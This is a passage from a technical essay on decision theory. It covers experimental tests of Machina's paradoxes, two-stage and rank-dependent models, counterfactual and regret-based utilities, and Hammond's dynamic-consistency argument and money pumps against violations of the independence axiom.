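*Betting on Machina's reflection example* reports that over 70 percent of subjects violated tail-separability. Aerts and colleagues found a weaker result. In their version with these payoffs scaled down, 123 of 200 people violated tail-separability, and in a version that varied the best prize instead of the worst, 130 did. Choquet expected utility requires people to be indifferent here, but the experiment didn't let them say so. If they were indifferent and chose at random, there would have been about 100 violations. The excess over 100 is too large to be chance, but it is modest.

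The same study tested the 50:51 example with smaller sums. Of the 200 participants, 116 preferred f₁ to f₂ and 126 preferred f₄ to f₃, as Machina suggested. However, only 59 made both of these choices, and 124 were consistent with the Choquet model. The best evidence for Machina is that only 17 violated the model in the opposite direction, by preferring f₂ and f₃. Random errors would produce a split as uneven as 59 to 17 only if people made more of them in one choice than in the other.

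Sharpe (2023), in *On the Ellsberg and Machina paradoxes*, lists several other models that the examples rule out, including the rule of judging each act by its lowest expected utility over a range of probabilities. One of the few models they do not rule out is a two-stage model that Uzi Segal proposed in 1987 and that Dillenberger and Segal defend. In this model, the agent considers each possible composition of the urn, finds the sure sum that would be as good as the act given that composition, and then treats those sums as the prizes of a further lottery. The agent evaluates both stages with the same formula, which violates independence. It also gives up the principle of compound lotteries, because it never multiplies the probabilities of the two stages together.

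For the 50:51 example they use Gul's formula with β = 0.2 and utility equal to money. The agent believes that 25 balls carry 1 and 25 carry 2, and that the other 51 are equally likely to be all 3s or all 4s. The calculation gives these sums:

| Act | If all 51 are 3s | If all 51 are 4s | Value of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $5,799 | $5,799 | $5,799 |
| f₂ | $6,868 | $4,861 | $5,773 |
| f₃ | $6,698 | $4,496 | $5,497 |
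| f₄ | $7,811 | $3,597 | $5,513 |

The agent prefers f₁ to f₂ and f₄ to f₃, by margins of about $26 and $16. Dillenberger and Segal show that the same formula also permits a strict preference in the reflection example. This defence shows that the choices are coherent under a known model, but the model does not specify the agent's beliefs, and Dillenberger and Segal chose beliefs that produce these preferences.

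A more severe test of the two-stage model came from two bets that Machina described in 2014. One had ambiguity between the two lower prizes and the other between the two higher ones. Machina expected ambiguity-averse people to prefer the second, but with β = 0.2 the model favours the first. In *Testing Axiomatizations of Ambiguity Aversion*, Chen and Schonger (2019) offered people this choice online, and 58 percent of 213 people and 64 percent of 432 people chose as the model predicts. However, they had replaced the middle prize with an equally good lottery, so both bets gave the same overall chances whatever the urn contained. The preference may therefore come partly from how the bets were presented.

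Joffily and van de Laar (2025), in *A Bayesian approach to the Machina paradox*, instead attribute the reflection choices to people's pessimistic prior beliefs about outcomes they haven't observed.

### Changing weights or changing worth

In rank-dependent models, a prize has the same utility in every state, but its weight depends on the other prizes. With state-dependent utility, each state is weighted by its probability, and a prize's utility depends on the state. A single choice often fits both accounts. Suppose rain has a known probability of ½, and someone would exchange a bet paying $100 if it rains for a sure $25. An agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money would do this, because r(½) = ¼. So would an expected utility maximizer who values each dollar three times as much in sun as in rain.

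Moving the prize from rain to sun distinguishes the rank-dependent agent from the state-dependent one. The rank-dependent agent also values $100 in sun at $25, because the lottery is the same, while the state-dependent agent values it at $75. The test works only if the agent accepts the given probability of rain, because someone who thought it was only ¼ would give the same two answers, $25 and $75, without any state-dependence.

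Another test, which needs no probabilities, is to change a prize that two acts share in some state and check whether the preference between them reverses. With state-dependent utility it never does, because the shared prize adds the same amount to the expected utility of both acts. State-dependence therefore cannot explain the Allais choices when people see the same numbered tickets both times, even if the tickets are correlated with some state the experimenter has overlooked. A rank-dependent agent's preference can reverse if the change alters the ranking of the states. An agent who fails both tests needs a model that combines state-dependence and rank-dependence.

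Neither test is possible if the data contain only prizes and probabilities. The agent with uncertain background wealth would exchange a half chance of $9,000 for about $5,560, $2,780 or $810, depending on how the gamble was correlated with that wealth. An observer who didn't know about the wealth, and treated utility as proportional to money, would infer that r(½) was 0.62, 0.31 or 0.09. A rank-dependent agent has only one weight for a probability of ½, so estimates that vary this much for the same prizes suggest that the observer has left out a state.

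## Value that depends on what might have happened

The value of a prize may depend on what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way or if the recipient had chosen differently.

### Fair chances and near misses

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, describe a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. Giving it to Ann would be just as good as giving it to Bob. Many people still think the hospital should toss a coin, so that the patient who goes without will at least have had a chance. The economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind in 1967 to criticize an argument that derives utilitarianism from expected utility theory. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a similar case in which a mother has one treat and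 two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright.

Another example, usually credited to Machina, concerns a traveller who likes a trip to Venice best, a film about Venice second and an evening at home least. The traveller has a 99 percent chance of winning the trip and must choose what to do if they don't win. They choose to stay at home, because the film would be painful to watch after just missing the trip.

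Neither preference fits a utility function over plain outcomes. The mother's preference requires ½u(first child) + ½u(second child) to be greater than both u(first child) and u(second child), but an average can't exceed both of the numbers it averages. This holds even if she slightly favours one child. The traveller's preference requires 0.99u(trip) + 0.01u(home) to be greater than 0.99u(trip) + 0.01u(film), but the reverse is true if u(film) is greater than u(home).

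The sure-thing principle also rules out the preference for a coin toss:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | Ann | Bob |
| Reversed toss | Bob | Ann |
| Ann outright | Ann | Ann |
| Bob outright | Bob | Bob |

The toss and "Ann outright" differ only on tails, when the toss gives the kidney to Bob and "Ann outright" gives it to Ann. "Bob outright" and the reversed toss also differ only on tails, when "Bob outright" gives it to Bob and the reversed toss gives it to Ann. Under independence, someone who prefers the toss to "Ann outright" must therefore prefer "Bob outright" to the reversed toss, even though the two tosses are equally fair.

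Most models that drop the independence axiom can't represent a preference for the toss either. Under betweenness, a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either one. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Buchak's risk-weighted formula never gives a lottery a higher value than its best prize. The quadratic formula is an exception. If φ is 10 when both draws favour the same patient and 14 when they favour different patients, giving the kidney outright is worth 10 and the toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 14 = 12.

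Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, ask whether the patients' attitudes to risk could justify the toss. If each patient values a half chance of the kidney at more than half the value of the kidney itself, then the two chances together are worth more than one kidney. But for patients with r(p) = p², a half chance is worth only a quarter as much as the kidney, so a planner who added up these values would refuse to toss the coin. Rank-dependent utility supports the toss only under rather special assumptions about how the planner's attitudes relate to the patients'. Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake.

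### Redescribing the outcomes

Defenders of the axiom usually reply that the outcomes are incompletely described. "Bob goes without after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Bob goes without because the hospital chose Ann without a toss", and someone who cares about fairness will give the first a higher utility. If giving the kidney to either patient has utility 12 after a fair toss and 10 otherwise, the toss has expected utility 12, and the hospital maximizes expected utility by tossing. Similarly, "watching the film after just missing Venice" can be worse than "staying at home after just missing Venice", even though watching the film is normally better than staying at home.

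The same repair worked for the umbrella and the suitcase, but it has a stranger consequence here. With outcomes described this way, the independence axiom also applies to an even mixture of "Ann gets the kidney without a toss" and "Bob gets the kidney without a toss". Nobody can arrange that mixture, because a fair coin that decided between the two would itself be a toss. In Savage's framework, people would again have to rank impossible acts, such as one that gives Ann the kidney "after a fair toss" whatever happens.

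Critics complain more generally that redescription empties the axiom of content, because we can make any choice fit by adding details to the outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) trace this complaint to decision theorists of the 1960s and 1970s in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* Howard Raiffa objected that if we relabel the zero prize in the Allais problem, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Tversky added that unrestricted redescription makes the theory empty as a standard of rationality as well as a description of behaviour.

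The philosopher John Broome proposed that we distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in fairness plausibly meets this condition, but a difference in which side of the room the coin landed on does not. A mother who cared about the side therefore couldn't use it to defend her choices.

Baccelli and Mongin object that "rational" could mean two things here. If it means only that someone's preferences are consistent, a mother may care about the side of the room as long as she does so consistently, and Broome's rule excludes very little. If it means that she has good reason to care, we need a theory of what is worth caring about before we can tell whether anyone has violated the axiom. Broome's rule then has real content, but most decision theorists have tried to avoid judging people's aims.

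Another objection, from the philosopher James Dreier, is that a reason that would justify a choice may not be the reason the person made it. Suppose a mother gives no thought to fairness and tosses the coin because of a muddled belief that tossing creates a little extra treat. A concern for fairness would make her choice rational, but she doesn't have that concern, so she really does violate the axiom. Dreier would ask people which outcomes they distinguish. The mother could answer easily, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that someone facing the Allais choices could say whether getting nothing on ticket 1 is one outcome or two.

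Baccelli and Mongin prefer to judge a redescription by what happens when someone develops it into a full theory. For the Allais choices, the usual redescription changes "nothing" to "nothing, with regret" on the one ticket where the gamble loses and the sure million would have paid. The sure-thing principle then no longer applies, because the gamble and the 10 percent chance of $5 million no longer give the same outcome on that ticket. This removes the conflict but doesn't explain why anyone makes the Allais choices. It is also incomplete, because someone who takes the sure million should feel regret too, on the ten tickets where the gamble would have paid $5 million.

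### Regret and disappointment

In 1982 David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, published theories in which the worth of a result depends on what the rejected option would have paid. Suppose that getting 1,000 more than the rejected option would have paid counts as an advantage of 1, 3,000 more as 5, and 4,000 more as 8. Getting less by the same amount counts as a disadvantage of the same size. The advantage or disadvantage therefore grows faster than the difference in money.

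We can apply these numbers to the common-ratio choices. The first is between an 80 percent chance of 4,000 (the riskier option) and a sure 3,000 (the safer one). In the second, the chances are 20 percent and 25 percent. The comparison depends on whether a separate draw settles each option or one draw settles both:

| Riskier pays | Safer pays | Advantage of riskier | Probability, first choice | Probability, second choice, separate draws | Probability, second choice, one draw |
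|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,000 | +1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 3,000 | −5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Average advantage | | | −0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

With separate draws, this person takes the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the 20 percent chance of 4,000 in the second, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did. The riskier option becomes more attractive in the second choice because it can now pay 4,000 when the safer one pays nothing. Suppose instead that one draw decides both options, with tickets 1 to 20 paying 4,000 under the riskier option and tickets 1 to 25 paying 3,000 under the safer one. The riskier option then never pays when the safer one doesn't. Each pair of unequal payoffs is exactly a quarter as likely as in the first choice, so the preference can't reverse.

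The regret explanation predicts that the common-ratio effect should disappear when the same random draw determines the outcomes of both options. An experimenter can test this without changing any prize or probability, so the explanation does more than relabel the outcomes.

Baccelli and Mongin apply a simple regret rule, which picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, to Allais's original choices on numbered tickets. In both pairs, choosing the safer option risks regret if the draw is one of the ten tickets that pay $5 million under the riskier option, and choosing the riskier option risks regret if the draw is ticket 1. The regrets are the same size in both pairs, so the rule never produces the Allais pattern. More elaborate regret theories don't produce it either when one draw settles both options, so regret can't explain why someone would keep the Allais choices with the ticket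 table in view.

Disappointment compares a result with what the same option would have paid in other states. It can produce the Allais choices even on shared tickets, as it does in Gul's model, because missing a near-certain million is more disappointing than missing an unlikely prize. But because it compares results across states, it violates the sure-thing principle when we describe the outcomes as sums of money. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither theory does both things the redescription was meant to do, which were to preserve the principle and allow the Allais choices. On shared tickets, regret does only the first and disappointment only the second.

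Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, add an argument from the two-stage form of Allais's choices. In this form, the gamble and the 10 percent chance of $5 million both give an 11 percent chance of entering the same smaller lottery, and differ only in what the other branch pays. Mongin and Baccelli see no reason for losing the smaller lottery to hurt more in one case than in the other, since the person has missed the same $5 million and can no longer receive what the other branch pays.

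This argument assumes that branches that can no longer be reached do not matter, which the disappointed traveller denies. It is stronger against someone who regards the disappointment as a mistake than against someone who wants a theory to take it into account.

Mongin and Baccelli would put regret into the rule for evaluating gambles and leave the outcomes as sums of money, because they think a utility function over outcomes "with regret" and "without regret" would be "utterly unpractical". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would instead keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function. These are partly different ways of representing the same preferences. Someone who starts with a utility function over everything that matters will find the expected utility rule natural, while an economist who observes only money will find it easier to change the rule.

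### Counterfactual desirability

Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes should include what might have happened, but they object to adding "fair" as an unexplained label. They think a theory should show what about a coin toss makes the result fair. They also want to treat fairness and regret as two cases of the same thing.

They start from a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which people have preferences among propositions, including propositions about their own acts. The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the possible worlds in which A is true, weighted by how likely each world is if A is true:

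Des(A) = Σ Des(w)Prob(w | A).

Jeffrey's theory doesn't require separability, but that alone doesn't solve the kidney problem. Under its main axiom, averaging, if A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" lies between that of A and that of B. So if the toss is just a way of making "Ann gets it or Bob gets it" true, it can't be better than both results.

Bradley and Stefánsson therefore add counterfactual propositions, which concern what would be true under some supposition. Jeffrey had wanted to do this but thought the problem unsolvable. The doctoral thesis *Decision theory and counterfactual evaluation* (Stefansson, 2014) had already developed the extension, along with an ethical theory based on it. In the simplest version, a full possibility pairs the actual world with the one that would have been actual under the supposition. The toss then becomes the proposition "Ann would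 get the kidney on heads, and Bob would get it on tails".

Someone who values fairness thinks that, if the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, it is better if Ann would have got it on tails than if Bob would have got it either way. If the first possibility is worth 12 and the second 10, and the values are the same when Ann gets the kidney, then the toss is worth 12 and giving the kidney outright to either of them is worth 10. Similarly, someone who cares about regret thinks that winning nothing after a risky choice is worse if the other choice would have guaranteed a win. Both preferences satisfy Jeffrey's axioms.

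However, the pairs don't fully capture fairness. Suppose the coin is so biased that Ann gets the kidney 99 percent of the time. The other patient would still have got it if the coin had landed the other way, so each result is still worth 12, and the biased coin is rated as highly as a fair one. To avoid this, we could describe the draw as 100 tickets and let the value of the result depend on how many tickets would have given the kidney to each patient. The later proposal to treat chances themselves as valuable deals with the problem more directly.

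### Separability and ethical actualism

Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish two ideas in Samuelson's coin argument. One is separability, which here means that the value of what would happen on heads doesn't depend on what would happen on tails. The other is ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters, so once the coin has landed heads, what would have happened on tails makes no difference.

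A planner can accept separability and reject actualism. Suppose a planner thinks the kidney does 10 units of good whoever gets it, and adds 1 if Bob would have got it had the coin landed the other way. "Bob outright" is then worth 11, "Ann outright" is worth 10, and each coin-toss plan is worth 10.5. This planner cares about what didn't happen, but ranks the four plans exactly as someone would who cares only about what does happen and slightly favours Bob, so an observer could not tell the two apart by these choices.

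One can also accept actualism and reject separability, because a counterfactual can be evidence about the facts. Suppose a prize is in exactly one of two boxes and you are about to open the first. Learning that you would find the prize in the second box if you opened it is bad news, even if you care only about what you actually get, because it means the first box is empty.

Bradley and Stefánsson prove that desirability takes the form of expected utility exactly when three conditions hold. (They also assume that if a supposition is true, what would happen under it is what actually happens.) The conditions are:

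- The value of what would happen under one supposition doesn't depend on what would happen under another that excludes it.
- If a supposition is false, it doesn't matter what would have happened under it.
- The probability of what would happen under a supposition doesn't depend on whether the supposition is true.

The first condition also requires an agent to treat what would happen under one supposition as probabilistically independent of what would happen under the other. The two-box example violates this because exactly one box holds the prize. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality can't require expected utility.

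This part of their argument is less convincing than the kidney example. In Savage's framework, the position of the prize is the state and opening a box is the act. Expected utility theory can handle the choice when it is described this way. The problem arises when the formula must hold for every way of dividing up the possibilities, including by what the agent does. Bradley and Stefánsson anticipate this objection and reply that a narrower version of the theory would still exclude people who care about what might have been.

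In the coin toss, the hospital has fixed in advance what would happen on heads and what would happen on tails, so knowing one gives us no information about the other. On their analysis, actualism does imply separability under these conditions. Samuelson's inference is then valid, and someone who prefers the toss has to reject its premise that only what actually happens matters.

Mongin and Baccelli criticize the use of Jeffrey's theory as a general foundation. Its main theorem requires an infinitely divisible set of propositions and gives every proposition except the impossible one a probability above zero. Preferences also do not determine a unique probability and desirability unless desirability has no upper or lower limit or the agent supplies separate judgements of likelihood. Jeffrey's theory therefore has the same problem of separating belief from value that arises with state-dependent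 utility.

### Utility over all potential outcomes

Statisticians have recently applied a similar idea to medical and legal decisions. Suppose a doctor must choose between a standard treatment, 0, and a new drug, 1. Each patient has two potential outcomes, y₀ and y₁, one for each treatment, only one of which will happen. An ordinary utility u(d; y_d) depends on the decision d and its result, while a counterfactual utility ũ(d; y₀, y₁) depends on the decision and both potential outcomes. A doctor who follows the principle "do no harm" can therefore use a counterfactual utility to count a death that the drug causes as worse than a death that it could have prevented.

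Koch and colleagues show that such preferences can satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence, if each outcome includes the decision, all the potential outcomes and the patient's characteristics. Their Theorem 1 applies the standard result to lotteries over these longer outcomes. A preference satisfies the four axioms exactly when the agent maximizes the expected value of some counterfactual utility. This utility is unique up to the choice of scale.

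This uniqueness requires more than choices between treatments for one group of patients. The agent must also compare, say, using the drug in one city with using the standard treatment in another where patients respond differently. Some of these choices are hypothetical, as are Karni and Schmeidler's comparisons across chances of rain.

A fifth axiom reduces counterfactual utility to ordinary utility. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries that involve the same decision for the same kind of patient and give the same probabilities for what actually happens to that patient, even if they differ in what would have happened under other decisions. Theorem 2 shows that this axiom and the other four are together equivalent to having a utility that depends only on the decision, its result and the patient's characteristics. The fifth axiom formalizes the view that only what actually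 happens matters, applied to decisions instead of coin tosses.

Koch and colleagues use the longer outcomes to reinterpret the common-ratio choices. With separate draws and the longer outcomes, each option in the second pair is a 1/16 chance of the matching option in the first pair and a 15/16 chance of a remainder, rather than a 25 percent chance of the matching option. In the remainder, the riskier and safer options would pay (4,000, 0) with probability 0.16, (0, 3,000) with probability 0.20 and (0, 0) with probability 0.64. These probabilities are the same for both options, but the remainders are different lotteries because the person has chosen the riskier option in one and the safer option in the other. There is no common third lottery, so the independence axiom doesn't require the choices in the two pairs to match.

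This removes the contradiction very easily. Every outcome includes the decision, so in any problem, two different decisions never share an outcome. Independence over the longer outcomes therefore can't rule out any pair of choices until we say more about ũ. The testable predictions come from assuming one particular form of regret and applying it to many choices, as in the table of regrets above.

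A regret formula also has to be plausible. Koch and colleagues use one of Bell's, in which someone who receives y when the other option would have paid y − r has utility y + 1 − e^(−λr). They report that it fits the common-ratio choices if λ is at least 0.003. At 0.003, getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 lowers utility by as much as losing about $163,000. This makes the formula hard to believe, though regret can fit the choices with much smaller losses of utility.

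### Russian roulette and a cycle of treatments

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil objected in 2025 that counterfactual utilities can lead to absurd choices. In their example, as Koch and colleagues describe it, someone must play Russian roulette with one of two guns. The first has a 1/6 chance of killing the player and the second a 1/7 chance. The utility function gives 1 point for choosing the first gun when only the first would have spared the player, and half a point for choosing the second when only the second would have. If the two results are independent, the first gun's expected score is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second's is ½ × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42. Maximizing expected utility therefore means choosing the gun that is more likely to kill.

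Koch and colleagues reply that the fault lies in the utility function, and that the same function can be sensible in other settings. Suppose a judge can either release people before trial or impose cash bail, and that 5/6 of them won't be rearrested if released, compared with 6/7 under bail. If each person's outcomes under the two policies are statistically independent, bail would prevent a rearrest for about 14 percent of people and cause one for about 12 percent. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might choose release. The example shows that this preference is intelligible, though a judge who counted bail as a burden on everyone could reach the same decision with an ordinary utility function.

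Gelman and Mikhaeil proposed calculating each option's probability of success first and then applying the counterfactual utility to those probabilities. The safer gun then ranks higher. But Koch and colleagues show that this rule violates independence even for the longer outcomes. Suppose the player will choose the second gun. In situation P only that gun would spare the player, and in situation Q only the first gun would, so P scores ½ and Q scores 0. In a mixture of 40 percent P and 60 percent Q, the second gun has the lower chance of sparing the player, so the mixture scores 0, the same as Q alone. Independence requires the mixture to be better than Q, because P is better than Q. Gelman replied to Koch and colleagues on a blog that he saw little appeal in utilities based on counterfactuals and had never found regret a sensible concept for decision theory.

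Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud raised a different problem in 2026, that counterfactual utilities can make preferences go round in a circle. Suppose three treatments lead to these levels of health, where higher is better:

| Treatment | More likely result | Less likely result |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4, with probability 5/6 | 1, with probability 1/6 |
| b | 5, with probability 1/2 | 2, with probability 1/2 |
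| c | 3, with probability 5/6 | 6, with probability 1/6 |

A doctor compares three treatments, a, b and c, two at a time and chooses the one that is more likely to give the better result. If the results are independent, b beats a with probability 58 percent, a beats c with probability 69 percent, and c beats b with probability 58 percent, so the doctor prefers b to a, a to c, and c to b.

Koch and colleagues answer that "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" are different outcomes, so the preferences over these more detailed outcomes contain no cycle. This again redescribes the outcomes, and it doesn't help a doctor who has to pick one of the three treatments. They suggest that such a doctor use a single utility covering all the treatments. If we score each treatment by the expected number of others it beats, a gets about 1.11, b gets 1 and c gets 0.89, so the doctor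 chooses a.

A ranking of this kind never contains a cycle, but it depends on which treatments the doctor includes. If c becomes unavailable and the doctor scores only the remaining two, b ranks above a. Keeping c in the comparison preserves the original ranking, but then the order of a and b depends on a treatment that no one can have.

For choices between two options at a time, Koch and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that leaves little room for regret. If a counterfactual utility treats the two options symmetrically, its choices are free of cycles for all lotteries and all correlations between them only if

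ũ(d; y₀, y₁) = u(y_d) + h(y₀, y₁),

where h doesn't depend on the decision. The term h adds the same amount to both options, so the agent chooses exactly like someone with the ordinary utility u.

### What the data cannot show

Even a doctor who is sure that counterfactual utility is the right standard may be unable to apply it, because we can never observe both potential outcomes for one patient. A trial can show how many patients survive under each treatment, but not how many would survive only with the drug or only without it.

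Suppose 50 percent of patients survive with the standard treatment and 60 percent with the drug. These rates fit a drug that saves 10 in every 100 patients and harms none, but they also fit one that saves 50 and kills 40 who would otherwise have lived. If the doctor gives a death the drug causes twice the weight of a death it prevents, the drug scores 10 in the first case and 50 − 80 = −30 in the second. A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. The doctor could choose the treatment with the better worst case, but Koch and colleagues note that this can be too cautious and may not settle the choice. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn reject the counterfactual approach altogether, calling it "dangerously misguided".

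Koch and an earlier co-author proved that a trial can always determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is a sum, with one term for each potential outcome. Koch and colleagues show that such a sum corresponds to an additional axiom, under which the agent may care what would have happened under each decision but not how those results are correlated. These sums can lead to choices that no ordinary utility would reproduce when there are three or more treatments, but with only two they always lead to the same choices as some ordinary utility. In particular, if a doctor with such a utility is indifferent between giving and withholding a drug when the patient would live either way or die either way, the doctor must weigh a death the drug causes exactly as heavily as a death it prevents.

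## Whether violating the axiom is costly over time

In a single choice, the agent with r(p) = p² gets the lottery it likes best. Defenders of the independence axiom therefore turn to choices made in stages, where some of the uncertainty resolves before the agent decides. They argue that an agent who violates the axiom will then abandon its plans or pay to stop itself from abandoning them.

### A choice in two stages

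Suppose the agent draws one of Allais's 100 tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million. If the ticket is one of 1 to 11, the agent learns only that it is in this range and must then choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are again 0, 1 and 2.

Before the draw, the agent prefers the plan of taking the million, which is worth 1, to the plan of gambling, which is worth 0.9901. But if one of the first eleven tickets comes up and the agent considers only what it can still get, it prefers the gamble, which is now worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to the million, which is still worth 1.

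A naive agent picks the best plan at each point without asking whether it will carry the plan out. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. A resolute agent sticks to its plan even where it would otherwise choose differently.

| Agent | Before the draw | On tickets 1–11 | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to take the million | Gambles | 0.9901 |
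| Sophisticated, no way to bind itself | Expects to gamble | Gambles | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated, able to bind itself | Pays to lose the option of gambling | Takes the million | 1 minus the fee |
| Resolute | Plans to take the million | Takes the million | 1 |

The sophisticated agent will pay any fee that lowers its utility by less than 0.0099. If the fee lowers it by 0.005, the agent ends up with a utility of 0.995 whichever ticket comes up. It could have had 1 on every ticket by keeping its money and turning down the gamble.

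The problem doesn't depend on these numbers. Another agent with the Allais preferences might take the million on tickets 1 to 11. If tickets 12 to 100 paid nothing, that agent would prefer the 10 percent chance of $5 million before the draw but switch to the million afterwards. If the agent were indifferent on tickets 1 to 11, a small bonus added to one option would break the tie.

### Hammond's argument

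Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived the independence axiom from two principles about decision trees. Under dynamic consistency, the agent carries out at each later point the plan it judged best at the start. Under consequentialism, it chooses at each point only by what can still happen from there on. (This has nothing to do with the ethical theory of the same name.)

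Suppose an agent prefers A to B. With probability p it will get to choose between them, and otherwise it will receive C. If it reaches the choice, C is no longer possible, so by consequentialism it takes A. By dynamic consistency, taking A must also have been its best plan at the start, so it prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C. The converse also holds. An agent that prefers the mixture with A plans to take A, does so when the time comes, and must therefore prefer A to B.

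Hammond used the names "consequentialism" and "consistency" differently. According to an AI-written summary of the paper, posted online as *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* and praised by Hammond, "consequentialism" in the paper means that the tree's shape doesn't matter if the achievable consequences are the same. "Consistency" means that the agent treats the rest of a tree as it would treat a new problem. The proof also assumes that the agent has an acceptable choice in every logically possible finite tree. Adding continuity gives expected utility, and also assuming state-independence gives a single utility function for all states.

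This argument does not apply to a traveller who values umbrellas in rain and sunglasses in sun. On learning that the day is sunny, the traveller wants sunglasses, just as they would have planned for that case. State-dependent utility, unlike non-separable preferences, creates no conflict between plans and later choices.

The proof requires every possible decision tree, which is a problem for anyone who defends the axiom by redescribing outcomes. According to the summary, anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret, must be part of the consequences. But an outcome like "Bob goes without after a fair toss" can't occur in a tree that contains no toss, so richer descriptions leave fewer trees to build the proof from.

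An agent can avoid Hammond's conclusion in several ways. Wakker (1997) reports in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* that Edi Karni and Zvi Safra gave up dynamic consistency and recommended sophisticated choice. The most common response is to give up consequentialism, as Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen did.

Others reject the principle of compound lotteries, which the derivation uses when it multiplies the probabilities along each branch. Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² first values the gamble on tickets 1 to 11 at 1.65, then treats that value as a prize with probability 0.11. The plan to gamble is then worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008, which is more than the sure million, so the agent plans to gamble and does so. But it values the same chances at 0.9901 when a single draw decides the outcome, so it would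 pay to have one draw split into two.

How much dynamic consistency restricts preferences therefore depends on what else one assumes. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, list results in which it imposes no restriction, requires betweenness, or requires expected utility.

### Machina's reply

Machina replied in 1989 that consequentialism assumes the separability in dispute. For someone with non-separable preferences, what they prefer in one branch of a gamble can depend on what the other branches offered. Telling this person to ignore a branch once it can no longer occur amounts to telling them to have separable preferences. On Machina's view, a risk that someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it can still affect what they want next.

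An agent of this kind evaluates its remaining options together with the risks it has already run. If one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn, the agent with r(p) = p² still counts the 89 percent chance of $1 million that it had before the draw. It therefore compares the same values as it did at the start, 1 and 0.9901, and takes the $1 million without going against any preference.

In Machina's example, a mother would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it outright to one of her children. Her daughter, Abigail, wins the toss. Her son, Benjamin, points out that their mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, and demands another toss. She answers that he has had his chance. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree to his demand, and he could repeat it if he lost again.

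It would be even worse if she slightly favoured Abigail. Dekel and colleagues note that someone with such preferences who judged only by what remained would never carry out the half of the plan they liked less. If the coin landed for Benjamin, she would toss it again, so only Abigail could ever get the treat.

The mother is clearly right to refuse another toss, but her case supports Machina less than it seems to. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) counts fairness as part of the outcome. After the toss, the mother can give Abigail the treat fairly, so she has no reason to toss again and doesn't need to consider branches she can no longer reach. The agent in the ticket draw can't use this answer because, by assumption, it cares only about money.

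Machina's approach also makes decisions harder. Wakker points out that each choice then depends on everything that might have happened in the past but didn't. Machina suggested that an agent could ignore old risks whose influence had faded.

Even choices the agent would have made in other branches can matter. In Wakker's example, a coin decides which options someone gets:

- On heads, they can take a half chance of $112, a half chance of $100, or a sure $40.
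- On tails, they can take a half chance of $100 or a sure $40.

With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, the best plan is to take the $112 gamble on heads and the $100 gamble on tails, for a value of 26.0. Taking $40 either way is worth 25.7. Suppose the $112 gamble is unavailable and the coin lands heads. If the person assumes that they would still have gambled on tails, the $100 gamble is better than $40, by 24.2 to 23.9. If they instead work out the best plan again, it is $40 either way, so they take the $40. Wakker argues that a resolute agent should work out the plan again, because otherwise its preference between $40 and the $100 gamble depends on whether a third option was available.

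### Money pumps

An agent is money-pumped if it ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. Gustafsson argues that preferences are irrational if they expose an otherwise rational agent to being money-pumped.

The naive agent is the easiest to exploit. Suppose it starts with an arrangement that pays $1 million on tickets 12 to 100 and gives the gamble on tickets 1 to 11. Before the draw, it pays a small fee to replace the gamble with $1 million. If one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, it pays again to get the gamble back. Whichever ticket comes up, it does worse than if it had refused all trades.

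A sophisticated agent, meaning one with foresight, wouldn't pay the first of these fees, because it would know it was going to trade back. But it can still be money-pumped. If it starts with a sure million and knows it would swap the million for the gamble on tickets 1 to 11, it will pay to rule out the swap, and so pays for a sure million it already had. *On The Independence Axiom* originally concluded that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps, but its author accepted this correction, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley made in a comment.

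Gustafsson uses this pump against any agent who prefers A to B but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A. It doesn't directly work against an agent who prefers A to B but is indifferent between the mixtures. For that agent, we can make A slightly worse while keeping it better than B. The agent should then prefer the mixture with B to the mixture with the worsened A, which is the reversal the pump requires. This extension requires transitivity, completeness and a dominance principle.

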